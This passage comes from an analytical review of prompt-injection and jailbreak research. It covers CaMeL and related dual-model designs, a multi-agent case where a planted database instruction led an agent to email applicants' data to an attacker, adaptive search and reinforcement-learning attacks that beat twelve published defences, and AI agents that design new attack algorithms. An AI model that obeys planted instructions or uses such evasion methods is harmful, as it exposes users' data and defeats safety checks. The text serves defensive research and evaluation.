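A stricter design prevents untrusted text from influencing the choice of actions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a privileged model that receives only the user's request and chooses the actions, and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by names such as "summary 1" and never reads them.

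Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, builds on this idea. Willison explains it with a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model turns the request into a short program, roughly like this:

1. email = fetch the last email
2. address = ask the quarantined model to find Bob's address in email
3. send the reminder to address

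The privileged model writes this program before the quarantined model reads the email. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't forward anything. The email's text also can't add a forwarding step to the program, which doesn't have one.

The attacker can still interfere with step 2, because the email might make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would then send the reminder to the attacker. The two-model design had this flaw. CaMeL deals with it by running the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from. Because "address" came from an untrusted email, the interpreter marks it as untrusted. Before step 3, the interpreter checks a policy, such as "send only to trusted recipients". If the address isn't on the user's list, it blocks the message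 or asks for approval.

#### The cost in useful tasks

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports independent tests of CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, each run three times, and compares CaMeL with Randori, the paper's own design. The table adds up the two attack categories the paper lists separately.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
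| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 432 of 432 |

With policies on, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 37.5% of its tasks. Separating the two models provided most of the protection, since only 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with the policies off. The policies stopped those five but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. They may be more useful than these results show, because they protect against attacks that change a value inside a legitimate plan, and a benchmark may contain few of those. The test had only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are also wide, at about 27 percentage points either way for the 37.5%.

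The policies block so many banking tasks because many ordinary tasks depend on untrusted text. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The account number comes from the file, so a policy that allows payments only to trusted recipients would block the payment. A commercial product could ask the user to approve it, but that brings back the problem of users tiring of approval requests. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

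Randori lets the privileged model choose in advance to trust certain values from untrusted sources. This keeps more useful tasks possible but weakens the guarantee, because an attacker may control a value that the model trusts. Randori also tests its program on simulated data before running it on real data. CaMeL instead repairs a faulty program while working on the real data, and untrusted text can have some influence on the error messages it uses for the repair.

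According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's policies are also limited because they check one step at a time, which makes it hard to express a rule about a whole sequence of actions.

#### Several agents together

CaMeL's guarantee also applies only to a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without policies. A coordinator passed work to the other two, one of which read a database while the other sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

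The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted and followed their programs. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treats everything in the coordinator's requests as trusted instructions. The third agent's privileged model therefore read the planted text and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

The researchers' remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the remedy. The gap between agents matters despite the 0.2% rate because an attacker who knows about it can design an attack to exploit it, as the researchers did. The remedy reduced the number of tasks completed, though less for the most capable models.

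### Solving the problem or containing it

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote in 2024 that stopping stronger attacks would probably take major advances in models' ability to tell instructions from data. Debenedetti was also lead author of the 2025 CaMeL paper, which assumes that attackers will always be able to fool the model. Researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere have moved in the same direction. Their paper, which Willison (2025) describes in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, proposes preventing agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks in exchange for better security.

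The NCSC has also become more pessimistic. In 2023 it suggested that prompt injection might become the SQL injection of the future, according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025 the agency's David C warned that it might be worse. He recommends using ordinary software controls to limit what a system can do, and keeping records detailed enough to reveal an attacker's failed attempts. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, he thinks a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

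AI companies have made similar admissions while continuing to train their models against these attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic said attacks on its browser agent still succeeded about 1% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5, and called this a meaningful risk. A month later OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also helped write the 2026 competition paper, which calls for defences in the design of the whole system as well as in the model.

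Models still need to improve because system design can't prevent every attack. CaMeL stops hostile text from determining which actions an agent takes, but not from corrupting its answers. If a hotel's web page contains an instruction to rank that hotel first, the quarantined model may follow it and give the user a bad recommendation, even though the program ran as planned. A better-trained model would follow such instructions less often. Poisoned databases and memories cause the same problem when they contain false statements but no instructions.

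For agents that can spend money or send files, however, the evidence favours containment. Every model in both competitions failed at least sometimes, and people kept finding new attacks throughout the second. David C endorses the rule that while such a system processes someone's text, it should have only the permissions that person would have. Under that rule, Maria's assistant could not search her files or send email after reading a stranger's message. This would have protected the spreadsheet, but it would also stop the assistant from answering a real supplier who asked for an invoice.

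## 2025 and 2026: how far the published results can be trusted

Most published success rates for defences come from the researchers who designed the defences. For language-model defences, they usually test against a fixed list of old attack prompts, or run a general attack method such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) looked for attacks that would beat each of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks got through, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Carlini had helped to break image-classifier defences in much the same way in 2018 and 2020.

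### Twelve defences attacked again

The automated attacks improve by repeated trial. In the search attack, a language model writes a candidate text, a program tries it on the defended system, and a second model scores the result from 1 to 10. The first model then receives some of its earlier attempts with their scores and writes new ones. Another attack uses reinforcement learning, which also updates the attacking model's parameters so that it gets better at beating that particular defence. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

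The table shows results on AgentDojo for the seven defences that a developer can add to an existing model, in this case Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard message that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | 28% | 99% | 75% |
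| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Detects injections | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Detects injections | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Detects injections | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and looks for repeated actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 0% | 71% | 39% |

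The other five defences did no better. The reported success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks against Meta's SecAlign model was 2%, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret key and flags any text that stops it from doing so. Its published results showed almost no missed attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attack evaded it every time. The same attack succeeded 100% of the time against StruQ, which trains a model on examples of injection, and against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to prevent jailbreaks. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds a specially computed prompt.

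The results for GPT-5 Mini are the clearest evidence that fixed attacks are a poor test. AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked on the model, even with no added defence, but the search attack worked 75% of the time. A developer who ran only the fixed attack could have concluded that the model needed no protection.

The 90% figure mostly reflects the models on which the defences did badly. The researchers tried each of the seven defences in the table with four models, and the search attack reached a 90% success rate in only half of the 28 combinations. With GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence. PIGuard was the hardest defence to beat, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

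The attackers had advantages that an outsider might not have. They saw the detectors' confidence scores and could make up to 800 attempts per test case. They could also use knowledge of a defence's design, which raised the success rate against MELON from 76% to 95% on one model. Most successful searches took far fewer than 800 attempts. The median was 13 against undefended Gemini and 46 when PIGuard protected it. But even 46 attempts could be risky if the target detects them. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) that each query a system flags may get the attacker's account slowed or suspended.

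Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and did not study how hard it was to break. A defence that fails their test may still stop a careless attacker. They also warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed.

They left out CaMeL and similar designs, which choose an agent's actions before it reads untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the test cases. That is a sound reason, but five of the researchers had also worked on the CaMeL paper, so the independent tests of CaMeL are better evidence of its strength. The team did test StruQ, a defence that one of its members, Sitawarin, had helped to invent.

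Competitors succeeded in all 29 of the test cases that were also used for the search attack, which succeeded in 69%. But this compares the combined results of hundreds of people with a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search attack did better than the other two.

Automated attackers can also exploit flaws in the scoring. While attacking StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times, which showed only that language models tend to echo what they read. The researchers therefore checked the attacks by hand.

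### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

A result can also mislead because of how researchers ran or reported an experiment. For *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues searched four security and four software engineering conferences for papers from 2023 and 2024 that depended on language models, and narrowed more than 1,000 candidates to 72. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls, then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was moderate, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

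The counts below include papers in which the reviewers thought a pitfall was only partly or probably present.

| Pitfall | Papers affected | Of these, papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| The paper does not identify the exact model | 62 | 0 |
| The model may have trained on the test data | 47 | 10 |
| The authors extend their findings to models they did not test | 34 | 5 |
| The input is too long for the model, which sees only part of it | 24 | 10 |
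| The prompt is inadequate, or the same for every model | 23 | 5 |
| The model may rely on irrelevant patterns | 22 | 2 |
| The training data comes from the web without checks for poisoning | 20 | 0 |
| A language model labels the data and nobody checks the labels | 15 | 9 |
| The model trains on text that other models wrote | 10 | 0 |

All 72 papers had at least one pitfall, and their authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found. The most common pitfall, failing to identify the exact model, affected 62 papers. It makes a result hard to reproduce but doesn't make it wrong, so these findings are less serious than they sound.

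The figure for leaked test data is also uncertain. In 27 of the 47 papers, the reviewers had no direct evidence of a leak and typically inferred one because the test data was online before the model's training ended. Evertz and colleagues then examined one likely case, a public collection of software flaws called PrimeVul. They gave seven models the first halves of 100 functions and 100 programmers' notes from the collection, and no model could complete any of them. This doesn't prove that the collection was absent from the models' training data, because models can memorize text without reproducing it when prompted, as the 2023 extraction attack on ChatGPT showed. But it suggests that some of the 27 inferred leaks didn't happen.

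Only 38 of the 72 papers study the security or safety of language models themselves. The rest use models as tools for security work, such as finding or repairing bugs in ordinary software. Some pitfalls matter more for that work. For example, about half of the flawed functions in three common collections are longer than 512 tokens, and several papers used a model with a 512-token input limit. On average, papers about the models' own weaknesses clearly had about 20% of the nine pitfalls, compared with 15% to 28% for the other topics, so leaving out the papers that use models as tools would change the overall results very little.

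For research on attacks, the most serious pitfall may be failing to identify the exact model tested. In one experiment, Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key, told them to protect it, and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it from each. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on another. They also tested copies of an open model, CodeLlama 7B, that different distributors had compressed to eight bits per parameter. The attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time on one distributor's copy and 63.3% on another's. A paper that reports only "CodeLlama 7B, 8-bit" could therefore be describing a fairly resistant model or a very weak one.

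The version matters just as much when a model does the grading. One version of GPT-4 caught 82% of the hateful posts in a labelled set, and a later version caught 41%. If a researcher used such a model to judge jailbreaks, an update could change the measured success rate even if the attack and its target stayed the same.

### More attacks than defences

Zhang argues that researchers put too much effort into attacks. Sixteen systematization papers (surveys of earlier security research) cite 644 different attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Security venues published 2.10 attack papers for every defence paper (189 to 90), while AI venues published 1.12 (332 to 297). NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI published more defence papers than attack papers, but the main computer vision conferences published far more attack papers.

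Zhang attributes this to the different standards that the two kinds of paper face. An attack has to work only once, against one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work against many attacks and on many models without making the system slow or inaccurate. Researchers who need publications therefore have a reason to prefer attacks, and Zhang concludes that the field should reward defence work more.

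The overall ratio depends heavily on which surveys Zhang included. One survey of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while another on certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Counting duplicates, the 16 surveys cite 1.40 attack papers for every defence paper. Without the survey of black-box attacks, the ratio would be 1.10, and without the one on certified robustness, it would be 1.92.

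Zhang also examined 21 other surveys and found an average ratio of 2.15, but averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites four attacks per defence and another cites four defences per attack, they are equally imbalanced in opposite directions, yet the average of 4 and 0.25 is about 2.1. Pooling the papers in the 15 surveys behind Zhang's average gives a ratio of 1.68. Including a survey of 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers, which is on Zhang's list but not in the average, lowers the ratio to 1.45.

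The results also depend on how Zhang labels papers. Zhang counts a paper as an attack if it mainly evaluates ways to exploit a weakness, so the retest of twelve defences would probably count as one, although it was meant to improve how researchers test defences. Zhang also counts tools for evading facial recognition as attacks, though the people who use them may want protection from surveillance.

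The gap between attack and defence papers seems to narrow after 2022, but Zhang rightly doesn't read this as progress, because surveys take years to write and publish and so miss much of the recent work. For the same reason, the counts are weak evidence about research on language models, most of which is recent.

Even an accurate ratio would not show that the imbalance is harmful. Zhang considers the objection that researchers must understand attacks before they can stop them, and replies that if this need were temporary, the imbalance should have shrunk between 2017 and 2022, but it grew. This reply would be stronger if researchers had been studying the same systems throughout, but as Zhang also notes, each new kind of model gives attackers something new to target.

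Another objection is that good defences exist but companies find them too costly or difficult to install. Zhang partly accepts this and widens the proposal to include engineering and maintenance, but doesn't say which incentives would work.

The retest suggests that the problem is the quality of published defences rather than their number. If attackers can beat all twelve of a varied set, publishing more of the same quality would improve the ratio without making anyone safer. The field needs defences that survive serious attempts to break them, and researchers can identify those only by doing more attack work.

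### Whether the problems have become harder

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the problems themselves have become harder. The paper's current subtitle is "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote both this paper and the retest, so the two are not independent judgements of the field.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image produces the wrong label, and a computer can check both conditions. A jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer is harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition. The attacker also has no natural limit and can write any prompt. For models with published parameters, researchers often let the attacker retrain the model as well. Studying retraining attacks on image classifiers would have been pointless, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can simply make it inaccurate.

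Machine unlearning, which means removing something from a trained model, has changed in the same way. It used to mean removing the influence of a particular record, so that nobody could distinguish the model from one that had never trained on it. Some methods do this exactly. Developers of language models now want to remove whole subjects, such as how to make biological weapons, without damaging the model's knowledge of biology. They can't list the documents that the dangerous knowledge came from, and it is unclear where that knowledge ends and the useful knowledge begins.

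Vague definitions also make the problems harder to solve. Without a precise measure of success, attackers have no good quantity to maximise, so their automated searches target a substitute, such as an agreeable opening to the model's reply. Searching over text is also harder than searching over pixels. Defenders need a limit on what the attacker may change before they can give a proof like that of randomized smoothing. Without that limit, they mostly train against known attacks or add filters.

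Defences are hard to evaluate. If the best automated attack is weak, its failure is poor evidence that a defence is strong. When a language model grades the answers and the defence filters them in a similar way, both can miss the same harmful text, and the defence can still get a nearly perfect score. Companies also update their models without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat the test.

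The argument is strongest for jailbreaks and unlearning and weaker for prompt injection. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an injection's goal is often clear, such as making an agent send an email, and that a program can check whether the agent sent it. CaMeL's restrictions on an agent's actions work without anyone defining every hostile text.

Rando and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that studying limited changes to images was always a stand-in for studying real security, and that the new problems look harder only because researchers have started to study real attackers. This may be true, but it doesn't make the new problems easier to solve. Another is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying correctly, because there are some answers a model must never give. They respond that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions.

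The best reply to Rando and colleagues is that newer models are harder to attack. They answer that average behaviour has improved but the worst case has barely changed, since most models still produce harmful text under attack. However, AISI found that an expert needed far longer to jailbreak a newer system than an older one. That finding measures the effort a skilled attacker needs, which is closer to the worst case than to the average. Although the comparison covers only two systems, the subtitle's phrase "not making any progress" is too strong. In the abstract, they warn only that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress.

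Rando and colleagues want each paper to state whether it aims to expose a practical danger or to advance scientific understanding. For scientific work, they recommend small, precisely defined problems. Such problems would make results easier to compare, but solving them might not protect real systems. Gilmer and colleagues made the same complaint about work on small changes to images.

### Attacks that AI systems help to write

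Finding strong attacks may be the first of the difficulties that Rando and colleagues describe to change, because language models have begun to do some of the work. In 2023 Carlini had GPT-4 write all the code for an attack on AI-Guardian, a defence for image classifiers published at a leading security conference that year. The attack left models protected by AI-Guardian no more robust than undefended ones. Carlini supplied the ideas and instructions, and GPT-4 saved him programming time.

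In the 2025 retest, language models wrote and improved most of the automated attacks within a procedure that people had designed. *Claudini* (2026) gives AI agents the job of improving the procedure itself. The agents write a new attack algorithm, run it, examine the result and revise the code. They have white-box access to the target, as GCG does.

One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that checks content against safety rules. The best algorithm the agents found succeeded on up to 80% of the requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons set aside for testing. No existing algorithm did better than 50%. Across the experiments, the comparison included more than 30 methods.

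That result may partly reflect how well the agents had tuned the algorithm to one model. A second experiment is better evidence that the agents' algorithms generalize. The agents developed algorithms to make three small open models produce randomly chosen tokens. These algorithms also worked for prompt injection against Meta's SecAlign model, which is much larger and was trained to resist it.

These results apply only to a few targets and to models whose parameters the attacker has. The agents could judge an idea only by running a complete attack, which made it difficult to explore half-formed ideas. A better setup might produce stronger attacks.

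*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks an agent over several rounds, changing its approach after reading each response. The agent has no memory of earlier rounds. If only the attacker's first message counts, the success rate is between 0% and 1%, so a test without later rounds would rate every agent as almost perfectly secure.

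If attack research becomes much easier, paper counts will be an even worse measure of what researchers have learned. A team could have agents produce a variant of an attack for each new model, give each variant its own name, and publish them separately. Iyer and colleagues already found one method under 29 names. The number of attack papers for each defence paper would probably rise too, even if conferences treated defence papers the same as before.

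Language models could have a more useful effect on testing. They can now do some of the analysis that, in Tramèr and colleagues' view, made adaptive attacks impossible to automate. In the reinforcement-learning part of the retest, the attacking model received the section of each paper that explains how the defence works. If such attacks become cheap and reliable, researchers could run them on their own defences before publishing, and reviewers could repeat them. This would help with the shortage of expert reviewers that Carlini described in 2020.

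An automated attacker could also become a new fixed test that developers design their defences to pass. Nasr and colleagues warn developers against treating the paper's attacks as a target, because a defence built to stop one attacker may fail against the next. For now, a defence that survives an automated attack should still be tested by skilled people who know how the defence works.

Attacks that need fewer resources would also help criminals, who seem to have relied mostly on simple tricks so far. The risk is greatest for models with published parameters, which anyone can download and attack in private as often as they like.
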